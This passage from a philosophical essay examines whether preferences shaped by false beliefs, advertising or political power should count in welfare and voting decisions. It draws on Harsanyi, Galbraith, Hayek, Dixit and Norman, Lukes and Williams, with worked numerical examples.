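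Schechter also mentions the possibility that a desire is fitting if and only if its object is good. Debunking would then work for basic desires much as it does for beliefs, but officials would have to judge what is good for people.

A defender of debunking might reply that desires rest on judgements of value. Perhaps Owen recoils from the job because he judges manual work to be beneath him. That judgement is a belief, or close to one, so learning that it came from his parents' snobbery discredits it as it would other beliefs. This reply works for many political preferences, because people usually have opinions to go with them, but it is doubtful as a general account of desire. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, denies that motivating attitudes have to involve judgements of value. A desire can also conflict with a judgement, as it does for Watson's woman who sees nothing wrong with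 divorce and still recoils from it. If Owen sincerely rejects his parents' opinion and the aversion remains, there is no judgement left to debunk. He may still have reason to ignore the aversion, but the reason is that he now disagrees with it, whatever caused it.

### Could every desire fail?

Debunking arguments can easily prove too much. Natural selection shaped people's basic motives because those motives helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and survival has no obvious connection with what is worth wanting. Sharon Street uses evolution to argue against the view that truths about value are independent of our minds. Schechter shows how someone might make a similar argument directly against our motives. If that argument worked, it would count against wanting clean air as much as against wanting the incinerator.

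This makes it harder to use debunking selectively. Some moral philosophers try to discredit particular evaluative beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins. Kahane argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that these attempts assume that there are objective truths about value, and that they are incompatible with the more sweeping argument made by Street and Richard Joyce. Political debunkers face a similar difficulty. An official who dismisses residents' enthusiasm for the plant on the grounds that its causes had nothing to do with value must explain why the causes of their wish for quiet streets were any better.

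Schechter suspects that people's motives are mostly apt and that there is a good explanation for this, though he doesn't give one in detail. An explanation is easy to imagine for some desires: children who burn themselves learn to dislike being burned, and parents who love their children notice what makes the children miserable. An explanation is harder to find for a taste for ceremony or a preference for living among people like oneself. The argument might leave these desires open to doubt even if nobody had ever manipulated anyone.

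Selective debunking is most secure when the person already has other desires against which to judge the suspect one. The resident who read the forged report wants clean air and jobs for her town, and she came to favour the incinerator because she thought it would provide both. The forgery gave her no reason to think the plant was clean, and we can see this without deciding whether clean air is objectively worth wanting or whether evolution made her want it.

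## Should preferences that rest on false beliefs be corrected before they are counted?

The forged emissions report misled the resident only about how to get what she already wanted. An aggregator could therefore try to correct her preference instead of discounting it, by replacing the false belief and working out what she would then prefer. It wouldn't have to judge her goals or find out how she came to have them.

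Correcting false beliefs works for things people want as a means to a further end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If she prefers the wood for warmth but it is too damp to burn, her preference rests on a false belief.

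### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour reveals, including any that rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. Harsanyi thinks social utility should depend on true preferences.

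He regards this as a way of respecting people's own standards. According to his principle of preference autonomy, only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good or bad for her. If we tell a friend that she wants something bad for her, we must mean that it conflicts with what she prefers "at some deeper level". (Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy and malice, even when they are true preferences, but that is an objection to their content.)

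Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* sets out Richard Arneson's version, which measures a person's welfare by her ideally considered preferences, those she would have on her own behalf after ideally long deliberation, in a calm mood, with full pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. Arneson argues that a state can use this measure without taking a view on what is good for people, because each person fills an "empty basket" with her own evaluations. Considering only what a person wants on her own behalf makes sense for measuring welfare, but it leaves out much of what people vote for, such as a tariff to save jobs in a town they will never visit.

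### Correcting one voter

Brandt's test lets vivid information weaken any desire, but the simplest kind of correction leaves a person's ends alone. Suppose Marta has to vote on a tariff. She cares only about her household's finances and values every pound equally. She believes that the tariff has an 80% chance of raising her pay by £1,000 a year and is certain to raise her costs by £300. She therefore expects to gain 0.8 × £1,000 − £300 = £500, and votes yes. In fact, the chance of a pay rise is only 20%. An aggregator that held her ends fixed, replaced that belief and recalculated would get 0.2 × £1,000 − £300 = −£100, and would count her as opposed. (All these figures are invented.)

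The correction changes her vote only if the real chance of a pay rise is below 30%. If it were 40%, she would be badly wrong about her pay but still have good reason to vote yes. The political scientist Arthur Lupia would call her competent in that case. Lupia, quoted by Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) in *Political Knowledge*, proposes judging a voter by whether she reaches the conclusion she would have reached with the best available information, however she got there. By that standard, a lie is no reason to change someone's vote if the truth would have led her to the same choice.

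But Marta may be wrong about prices too. Suppose the tariff would really raise her costs by only £100.

| Beliefs used | Chance of pay rise | Extra costs | Expected result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 80% | £300 | +£500 | Yes |
| Belief about pay corrected | 20% | £300 | −£100 | No |
| Both beliefs corrected | 20% | £100 | +£100 | Yes |

Correcting only her belief about pay moves her vote away from the one she would cast if she knew both facts. Harsanyi and Arneson avoid this problem by requiring all the relevant information. A real aggregator would have only some of it, so its corrections could move votes further from the ones people would cast if fully informed.

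The calculation can also go wrong by leaving out one of the person's goals. Perhaps Marta would give up £150 a year to keep a neighbour's factory open, and the tariff would do that. She should then support the tariff even if it gives her only a 20% chance of a pay rise and adds £300 to her costs, because the total comes to +£50. An official who assumed that she cared only about her own finances would count her as opposed.

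### Agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs

False beliefs can also make a collective decision misleading when nobody knows who is mistaken. According to the Pareto principle, a standard assumption in welfare economics, society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. He imagines a proposed bridge between a poor country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to end the old way of life, which they dislike. The others value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks it gives an international organisation no case for funding the bridge.

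Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, though either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If a duellist thinks his chance of winning is *p*, his expected utility from fighting is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) = 6*p* − 5

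This is above zero only if *p* is above 5/6, about 83%. Each man is 85% sure he will win, so each expects a utility of 0.1 and prefers to fight.

They can't both be right, since their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. If they agreed that the first man's chance was *p*, the second man's expected utility would be 1 − 6*p*. Their expected utilities would add up to −4 for any *p*, so at least one of them would want to call off the duel. At even odds, each man's expected utility would be −2.

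Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle. They call an option a "lottery" if everyone agrees on the probabilities of its outcomes. Under their condition, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who is likely to win. Assuming that individuals and society all maximise expected utility, they prove that the condition holds if and only if society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, society would assign a utility of −2 to either man's death and 0 to no duel, so it would prefer no duel. The restricted condition itself only stops society from citing the men's agreement to justify the duel, and doesn't imply that the duel shouldn't take place.

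Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a less demanding restriction. People may disagree about probabilities, as long as some single belief would give them all the same preference if they shared it. An inventor who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor who gives it 30% can pass this test, because their deal would suit both at either figure. Two people betting against each other on the price of oil can't pass, and neither can the duellists. To apply this test, an aggregator needs to know what people value, but not what they believe.

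A propagandist could deliberately produce spurious unanimity. To win support from both groups, the company behind the incinerator might use leaflets to tell shopkeepers that the incinerator will increase traffic near them and tell families that it will reduce it. At least one group must be mistaken. An aggregator could discover this by comparing the leaflets, but would need the right traffic figures to correct anyone's vote. People can also agree spuriously on a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds threshold because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

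Mongin's objection doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, and it doesn't obviously apply to elections. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. He suspects that spurious agreement is a problem for sovereignty too, but not serious enough to call sovereignty into question. This is plausible if a vote is an equal say, because citizens can have a say without having the same reasons.

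Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball in private, and put it back, from an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Each draws a white ball and assumes that the other probably drew a black one, so both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of problem, which Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", as an objection to the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed. In this example, the two people could solve the problem by talking, because each could make the same inference after hearing the other's answer. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) explains that people who consider the same range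 of probabilities reasonable may still agree spuriously by relying on different probabilities within that range.

### Simulating a better-informed public

Political scientists have tried to estimate people's "enlightened preferences", meaning what they would want if they were better informed. Ahlstrom-Vij describes the usual method. Researchers survey people's political preferences and demographic characteristics and test their political knowledge. They fit a statistical model of how preferences vary with knowledge and demographics. Then they raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leave the other characteristics unchanged, and use the model to predict what each person would prefer. For example, the model predicts a badly informed pensioner's vote from the votes of well-informed people who resemble her in age, income and so on. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson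 Quarterly, Larry Bartels describes making this sort of comparison for the presidential elections of 1972 to 1992.

Ahlstrom-Vij reports Bartels's results and those of Scott Althaus, André Blais, Henrik Oscarsson and Yosef Bhatti. He adds his own estimate for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2019 survey.

| Researcher | Preferences simulated | Gap between actual and "fully informed" preferences |
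|---|---|---|
| Bartels | US presidential elections | Democrats did almost 2 points better, and incumbents almost 5 points better, than they would have with informed voters |
| Althaus | Survey questions on policy | 6.5 points on average |
| Blais | Six Canadian elections | 2.3 points on average |
| Oscarsson | Six Swedish elections | Average net gain of 2.7 points for parties of the right |
| Bhatti | European Parliament elections in three countries | 3.5 points on average |
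| Ahlstrom-Vij | UK referendum | 4.3 points |

Most of these gaps are small, but they could decide a close election. The simulations suggest that three of the twelve Canadian and Swedish elections would probably have turned out differently. The changes don't all favour one political side. Althaus found that informed opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

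The method's main weakness is its assumption that informed and uninformed people with the same recorded characteristics differ only in what they know. People who follow politics may also have different personalities, values or party loyalties, which could explain both why they learned more and why they vote differently. The estimated effect of knowledge would then include the effects of these traits. Michael Hannon, whom Ahlstrom-Vij discusses, suggests that partisanship leads people both to learn about politics and to reason in biased ways. If he is right, raising everyone's knowledge score may partly simulate a public of keen partisans. Unlike Marta's correction, the method also doesn't hold people's ends fixed. If informed people value equality more than uninformed people, the model changes what people want as well as what they believe.

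The knowledge tests are also in dispute. "Fully informed" means only a perfect score, and Ahlstrom-Vij's British estimate uses just four true-or-false questions. Lupia complains that such questions reflect the outlook of a small group of academics, journalists and "politicos". Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a question can indicate political knowledge even if a competent voter doesn't need to know the answer. Knowing that the House of Commons has more than 100 members, for example, is a sign that someone keeps up with politics. This is a good defence of the tests, but it makes the statistical problem harder to dismiss. If the answer matters only as a sign that someone follows politics, then raising a person's score may simulate making her a different kind of person, rather than just telling her some facts.

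### Is there an informed preference to find?

Better data wouldn't help correct someone's preferences if there were no fact about what they would want with full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes between gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. If Marta has never compared cheaper electricity with a cleaner river, learning the price and the pollution levels may not settle which she prefers, since she could reasonably decide either way.

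Voorhoeve raises another problem for Arneson. People care which preferences they have, and those preferences can change. Paul is a struggling artist with a low opinion of banking. On a scale from 0 to 1, he rates his present life at 0.8, and the life of a successful banker with a banker's preferences at 0.3. If he went to business school and acquired those preferences, he might rate the banker's life at 1 and be glad he had changed. Both ratings could be fully informed, so more information can't help us choose between them. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable. That may be sensible, but it gives up Harsanyi's principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion.

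Harsanyi's phrase "at some deeper level" also suggests that true preferences already exist underneath the manifest ones, but his definition describes only what a person would prefer in conditions she may never have been in. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call the attempt to recover such preferences "preference purification". They object that it treats a human being as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. A diner might choose cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it isn't, without getting any fact wrong or reasoning badly. There may then be no error to remove and no single preference to recover. The objection has less force against correcting Marta's belief about her pay. She wants more money and is wrong about how to get it, and we can see that without imagining an inner agent.

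A more practical worry is that correction gives power to whoever chooses the facts. An official who opposed the tariff could, using only true facts, correct Marta's belief about pay and leave her belief about prices alone. Even an honest official would have to take sides on uncertain questions. Harsanyi himself thinks that the most important source of moral and political disagreement among people of goodwill is different judgements about the future. If so, an official who corrected those judgements before counting votes would decide much of what people hold elections to decide.

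### Telling people and asking again

The official could instead give Marta the figures for pay and prices and let her vote again. He wouldn't need a complete list of her goals or a theory of her deeper self, and if the facts left her torn, she would decide for herself. Supporters of the tariff could supply any facts he had left out. The duellists might reconsider if each learned how confident the other was, although each might also dismiss the other's confidence as foolish.

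Giving people the facts and asking them again avoids only some of the problems. Somebody still has to choose and explain the facts, and persuasive explanations, including those written by AI systems, aren't always accurate. Because asking again takes time and money, simulations could help identify the decisions most worth revisiting. They would then only have to be good enough to justify asking people again, which is a lower standard than they would have to meet to replace people's votes.

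Even this would not undo the effects of some propaganda. A campaign might truthfully report that three factories hired workers after an earlier tariff, but not mention the ten that closed. A fact-checker would find no false statement, yet Marta might still come to believe she had an 80% chance of a pay rise. Harsanyi's standard covers this case in principle because it also requires the missing facts, but someone would have to notice they were missing. The campaign could also show her one laid-off worker's true story so often that she came to care much more about job losses, while her estimates of pay and prices stayed accurate.

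Propaganda could instead give Marta a new end. Suppose years of patriotic films have led her to value national self-sufficiency for its own sake, enough to give up £400 a year for it. Even with a 20% chance of a pay rise and £300 in extra costs, the tariff is now worth £300 to her. A procedure that holds her ends fixed counts the £400 in full, and showing her the correct wage figures won't change her vote, because she already believes them.

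## Do wants created by advertising count for less?

The patriotic films gave Marta a new end, and learning the correct wage figures couldn't remove it. Much commercial advertising is also meant to give people new ends. A perfume advertisement may make no factual claim, and a woman who wants the perfume because of it needn't be mistaken about anything. Any reason to give her want less weight has to be based on how she acquired it.

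### Galbraith's circle

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, offered such a reason. He was attacking the assumption that a rich country still urgently needs to produce more consumer goods. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual case for producing more goods is that people urgently want them.
2. If producing goods also creates the wants that the goods satisfy, those wants can't show that the production was urgent.
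3. As a society gets richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. So we can't assume that people in a rich society are better off when production is higher.

The third premise covers two processes. People copy their neighbours, so one household's new car makes the next household want one. Producers also advertise, and Galbraith thought the central function of advertising was to create new desires. He called this dependence of wants on production the dependence effect. He concluded only that welfare *may* be no greater at a higher level of production.

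Galbraith accepts that a want can have a strange origin and still be worth satisfying. He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up, he might do better to reduce their number than to keep trying.

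Elsewhere in the chapter he makes stronger claims. He writes that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them. He also argues that a hungry man never needs to be told that he needs food, so people whom advertisers can influence can't want anything very badly. That inference is weak, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure and no symptoms may well need to be told that she needs pills, yet her need is urgent.

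### Hayek's reply

In 1961 the economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people wouldn't want most of the amenities of civilisation if nobody produced them, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that this makes other wants unimportant, since the same argument would make literature worthless. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek's taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools teach children to like poetry, but nobody concludes that the children's enjoyment counts for nothing.

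This is a good answer to the claim that urgent wants must originate with the person. That claim would disqualify nearly everything people have learned to care about. Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer competes with other producers and with the example of other consumers, so it is only one influence among many. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want. Hayek and Galbraith therefore disagreed partly about how well advertising works.

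The circle Galbraith describes, in which production creates the wants it satisfies, is harder to dismiss. Suppose an advertisement makes a man ashamed of his teeth, and he buys a whitener and stops being ashamed. He is back where he started, except that he has spent money. Galbraith's claim that production "only fills a void that it has itself created" fits this case. It doesn't fit a girl whose teacher makes her want to read Austen, because the novels give her something she didn't have before she wanted them. His second premise is plausible when satisfying a want merely removes a discomfort that the seller caused, but literature is a good counterexample to anything more general.

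It also seems to matter that the whitener company profits from the shame, because this affects how much we can infer from a sale. If a man pays £20 for a whitener because friends with nothing to gain tried it and liked it, his purchase is some evidence that it will do him £20 worth of good. If the seller produced his willingness to pay, and could have done so however useless the whitener was, the purchase is much weaker evidence. Hayek doesn't answer this version of the argument. It is a reason to be careful about inferring welfare from sales, but it doesn't make the want worthless. Profit alone can't discredit a want, since publishers profit from people who love Austen, and the engineer who answered the resident's questions about the incinerator may have been on the company's payroll.

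### Tastes before or after?

Economists usually measure the benefit of a purchase by the most the buyer would pay for it. Advertising can change that amount, so they have to decide whether to use her tastes before the advertising or after it. Dixit and Norman worked out the consequences of each choice in *Advertising and Welfare* (1978).

Suppose a perfume company with no competitors sells to one customer, Nadia, at a single price per bottle. To keep the sums simple, bottles cost nothing to make, and Nadia buys each one that is worth at least its price to her. (The figures are invented.)

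| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Nadia of a first bottle | £10 | £13 |
| Value of a second bottle | £6 | £10 |
| Value of a third bottle | £2 | £7 |
| Most profitable price | £6 | £7 |
| Bottles sold | 2 | 3 |
| Revenue | £12 | £21 |

The campaign costs £4, and its only effect on what anyone consumes is that Nadia gets a third bottle. That bottle is worth £2 by her earlier tastes, which makes the campaign a net loss of £2, but £7 by her later tastes, which makes it a net gain of £3. What she pays for the perfume doesn't affect either total, because the company receives it.

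The company's revenue rises by £9, so it would run the campaign even if it cost £8. At that cost the campaign would be a waste by both standards, since the third bottle is worth less than £8 to Nadia both before and after the campaign. The company gains too much from advertising partly because Nadia now pays £1 more for each of the two bottles she would have bought anyway. Dixit and Norman found more generally that when advertising raises prices, the market supplies too much of it, even if we judge by people's later tastes and count the company's profits as a benefit. A critic of advertising therefore doesn't always have to show that people's earlier tastes were truer.

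Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, gives a simple model in which it makes no difference whether welfare is judged by people's tastes before or after advertising. Two groups trade, and one uses up some of its goods on promotion, which makes the other willing to trade on worse terms. In the case Steedman draws, the promoters end up consuming more of both goods. The total supply hasn't grown, so the other group must consume less of both and is worse off by both its old tastes and its new ones.

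Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman's result can fail when there is more than one consumer. The result assumes that before the campaign the product already goes to the people who will value it most afterwards. Suppose instead that Omar buys a bottle of perfume that is worth £6 to him, and the campaign makes a bottle worth £20 to Lena, who had never considered it. If the price rises and Lena buys the bottle instead of Omar, there is a gain of £14, judged by tastes after the campaign, even though the company sells no more perfume than before.

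When the two standards disagree, an economist still has to choose between them. Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in a textbook chapter also called *Advertising and Welfare*, use earlier tastes if the advertising was purely persuasive and later tastes if it was informative. In their example, an advertisement tells people that broccoli is good for them. People who already ate broccoli were getting the health benefits without knowing it, so their later tastes are a better guide to what it was worth to them all along. This seems right, but it requires a formation criterion, because an economist has to know what kind of influence changed Nadia's tastes before deciding how to measure her welfare.

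### Could tastes have stayed the same?

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid the choice by treating people's underlying tastes as fixed. They regard an advertisement and its product as complements, which means each makes the other more valuable, like a printer and its ink. Marginal Revolution's *Did Gary Becker prove that advertising is informative?* (2006) gives the example of Nike shoes, which make their owner cool if advertising has given them a cool image among his peers. On this view he wanted to be cool all along, and the advertisement supplied one of the things he needed for that.

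Under this theory, Nadia used to have two bottles worth £16 in total and now has three bottles with a glamorous image, worth £30. If we count the whole increase as a benefit, the £4 campaign produces a net gain of £10. The same sales can therefore count as a loss of £2, a gain of £3 or a gain of £10.

For Becker and Murphy, an advertisement can be a "bad", something people would pay to avoid, and still make them more eager to buy the product. Advertisers then have to compensate the audience, for instance with free television programmes. The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, thinks that by this test most of what we call advertising is a bad. He adds that an advertisement can work by making people discontented with what they already own. Nadia would pay more for perfume if the campaign made her feel better with it, but also if it made her feel worse without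 it. Her purchases might be identical in both cases, but the £10 gain depends on her feeling better with the perfume. Advertisers also have to compensate her only if she can refuse to see the advertisement, and she gets nothing for walking past a billboard on her way to work.

The theory's main assumption is that people have a stable utility function that includes advertisements among the things they consume. We can then redescribe almost any change of preference as a constant preference responding to something new. If a man leaves a hypnotist's session with a passion for beekeeping, then on this theory his tastes never changed, and the session is a complement to beekeeping. This may predict well how many hives he will buy. But it can't tell us whether his passion should count for less because a hypnotist produced it, since it leaves out the difference between giving people more of what they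 want and changing what they want.

### Arrington and Crisp on autonomy

Philosophers have argued about the same cases in terms of autonomy. In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Robert Arrington asks whether techniques such as subliminal messages and puffery (exaggerated praise of a product) interfere with autonomous desire, rational desire or free choice, and whether they amount to control. He concludes that advertising doesn't inherently, or even often, violate autonomy in any of these senses. On free choice, for example, he holds that people act freely when they act for a reason, and that people who respond to advertisements usually do.

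Acting for a reason seems too easy a standard. Roger Crisp, Arrington's main critic, gives the example of a cinema audience who saw hidden frames advertising ice cream. They had a reason to buy some, since ice cream is nice. In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp argues that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of decision. Like Frankfurt, he relies on second-order desires. He thinks many people have, and everyone ought to have, a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. On his view, persuasive advertising overrides autonomy because it goes against that desire. If overriding autonomy is wrong, other things being equal, so is persuasive advertising.

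Crisp's argument depends a lot on the words "without their knowledge". It is convincing about the hidden frames but less so about billboards, because people who see a billboard know that somebody is trying to sell them something, even if they don't know how the picture affects them. Crisp also has a stronger case against the advertiser than against counting Nadia's want, because the second-order desire he describes is about how others treat us rather than what we end up wanting. Nadia might resent the perfume company's methods and still love the perfume, much as Christman's pianist loved playing and hated how she was taught.

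He also rejects an argument from the economist Philip Nelson that consumers benefit from persuasive advertising even if it overrides their autonomy. Nelson reasoned that companies whose products people will want to buy again gain the most from being remembered, and therefore from advertising. People who follow advertisements without thinking may then do quite well. If Nelson were right, a want produced by a meaningless jingle would still have some connection with the quality of the product, and would be harder to debunk. But researchers haven't found a consistent link between how heavily companies advertise a product and how good it is.

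### How much does advertising change what people buy?

Evidence on sales is relevant to Galbraith's third premise and Hayek's doubts about it. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. They used differences in the amount of advertising for each brand, between local television markets and from week to week, to estimate how advertising affects sales. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where people are similar but see different advertisements.

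The effects were small. For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by about 0.014%, so doubling the advertising would raise sales by roughly 1%. About two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of the brands, spending slightly more on advertising would have lost money. The advertising evidently did little to make people want these companies' products, which supports Hayek.

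Some advertising also moves customers between brands without making them buy more overall. Jon Nelson and John Moran estimated in 1995 that this was the main effect of alcohol advertising, with little or no effect on total drinking. Evidence about bans is mixed. Schneider, Klein and Murphy found in 1981 that the American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising had increased smoking, but Baltagi and Levin later disagreed. Galbraith's argument is about the total demand for goods, so advertising that only persuades beer drinkers to switch brands does little to support it.

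A study of people who moved between American states suggests that preferences build up over a lifetime. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) compared migrants' purchases with those of people in their old and new states. Migrants in the same state face the same shops and prices, so lasting differences in what they buy can show the influence of where they used to live. About 60% of the gap in brand purchases between the old and new states closed as soon as people moved. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close.

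Suppose a coffee brand has 30% of the market in one state and 10% in another. People who move from the first state to the second would soon make about 18% of their coffee purchases from that brand, and two decades later the figure would still be above 14%. Before moving, they had been exposed to advertising, but also to their parents' coffee at home and the local shops, and they had drunk the coffee for years. The study shows that brand preferences can last for decades, but not how much of them advertising caused.

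Advertising as a whole may have a large effect even though the television study found small ones. The study estimates what happens when people who already see a great many advertisements see slightly more for one brand. Comparing neighbouring counties can't reveal the effect of anything their residents have in common, including a lifetime of being told that buying things will make them happier. Rival perfume companies may take few customers from one another but together make it seem normal to wear perfume. Hardly anyone pays for advertisements in favour of wanting less, and Steedman describes a common complaint that advertising as a whole encourages a narrow view of what matters in life.

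Consumers copying one another could make the combined effect larger. Hayek expected the example of other consumers to offset pressure from any one producer, but he acknowledged that once advertising has won over some people, their example influences the rest. If Nadia's friends start wearing perfume because she does, the campaign will also affect people who never saw it, possibly in another television market.

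None of this is evidence that the combined effect is large. Measuring it would require a comparison with a society that had never had commercial advertising, and such a society would probably differ from ours in many other ways. A cost-benefit analyst could estimate how much of the demand for one brand of perfume came from its latest campaign, and would often find very little. She would have no comparable way to estimate how much people would want perfume, new clothes or bigger cars if nobody had ever advertised them.

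## Can a majority shaped by those in power make their rule legitimate?

A government that persuades people to keep it in office gains authority over everybody, including those it failed to persuade, whereas a perfume company that makes Nadia want more perfume gains only her money. Suppose one party has run the incinerator town for twenty years. It owns the radio station, chooses the school textbooks and controls most of the jobs. Sixty of the 100 residents vote to keep it in power and forty vote against. The count is accurate, and the sixty sincerely support the party. A government is legitimate, as the term is used here, if it has a right to rule and not just the ability. If the party's own power explains why the sixty support it, their votes may do nothing to establish that right.

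### Manufacturing consent

The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that people respond to pictures in their heads because the world is too large and complicated to know at first hand. They fill the gaps with stereotypes and what others tell them, so anyone who controls access to events, as army censors did in the First World War, can influence those pictures. Lippmann thought citizens could never escape this dependence, but better institutions could limit its abuse. He wanted independent experts to organise the facts, mainly for officials. That might improve decisions, but it wouldn't make the voters' consent any less manufactured.

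Edward Bernays, who made his living as a public relations consultant, considered manipulation both unavoidable and useful because he thought a mass society couldn't function without an "invisible government" of persuaders. In *Propaganda* (1928), he advised working through people whom the public already trusts. He suggested, for example, that a company that wants to sell more bacon should get doctors to say publicly that bacon is wholesome.

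In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter compared voters with shoppers. A pretty girl on a poster can't sell a bad cigarette forever, he argued, because smokers eventually notice the taste. But a voter has little reason to think hard about policy, because her vote has almost no effect on it and she rarely gets such clear feedback. Politicians and interest groups exploit this, and the popular will becomes "the product and not the motive power" of politics. Schumpeter thought this was largely unavoidable, so he defined democracy as a method by which leaders compete for votes to gain the power to decide. By his definition, the sixty votes settle who governs as long as the party faced real competition.

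Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky tried to explain in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) how news could favour the powerful without official censorship. They described five filters: concentrated private ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on government and business sources, organised complaints about unwelcome coverage, and anticommunism. Editors who have absorbed these limits may regard their choices as ordinary news judgement. As evidence, Herman and Chomsky reported that leading American media gave more coverage to the murder of one priest in communist Poland than to the murders of a hundred religious workers in Latin American countries friendly to the United States.

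The comparison is striking evidence about what the media publish, but it does not measure how far such coverage changes what people want. Herman and Chomsky thought the bias was avoidable because it came from particular institutions, and they hoped community and non-profit media would reduce it.

### Conflict that never appears

The simplest way to study power is to find an open dispute and see who wins. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that powerful people can also win by keeping a dispute off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a third dimension, shaping people's wants so that they have no grievance to raise. A researcher who recorded every complaint would then find no conflict.

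Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to campaign, because its reputation for power seems to have discouraged people from raising the issue. Lukes thought the people of Gary had an interest in not being poisoned, whether or not they demanded clean air.

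That seems right, but he had to assume that cleaner air wouldn't put them out of work. If it did, some steelworkers might reasonably have preferred the smoke. Lukes's general answer was that people's real interests are what they would choose if they could decide independently of the power in question. We can't observe that choice directly, and silence could mean contentment, fear or resignation. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when control over them weakens. He mentioned low-caste Indians who converted to religions that rejected caste, which suggests that at least some of them had never fully accepted their position. Such evidence is useful, but it is least likely to exist where the powerful have been most successful.

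### The critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, asks instead when people's acceptance of a government helps to justify it. Answering this doesn't require a complete account of their real interests.

Williams says the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state that terrorises its subjects is part of the problem it was supposed to solve. So if a state coerces someone and also claims that she would be wrong to fight back, it owes her a justification that goes beyond its ability to coerce her. Williams calls this requirement the Basic Legitimation Demand. The Spartans did not claim that the Helots would be wrong to fight back. They held the Helots in slavery and openly regarded them as enemies, so Williams treats the case as a kind of internal warfare.

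A state might try to meet the demand to justify its power by drilling people into accepting its justification. According to Williams's critical theory principle, their acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify. Otherwise the state could use its power to create the evidence that its power is justified. Williams considers the principle sound, but says it is hard to decide what "produced by" means.

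Williams had worked on that difficulty earlier, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He considers a society in which one group has more power than another and both believe a story that makes this seem fair. The disadvantaged may grumble, but they mostly accept the story and raise their children to accept it. In his initial version of the principle, if the power of the advantaged is the basic cause of this acceptance, the acceptance doesn't make the system legitimate, and the system is to that extent unjust.

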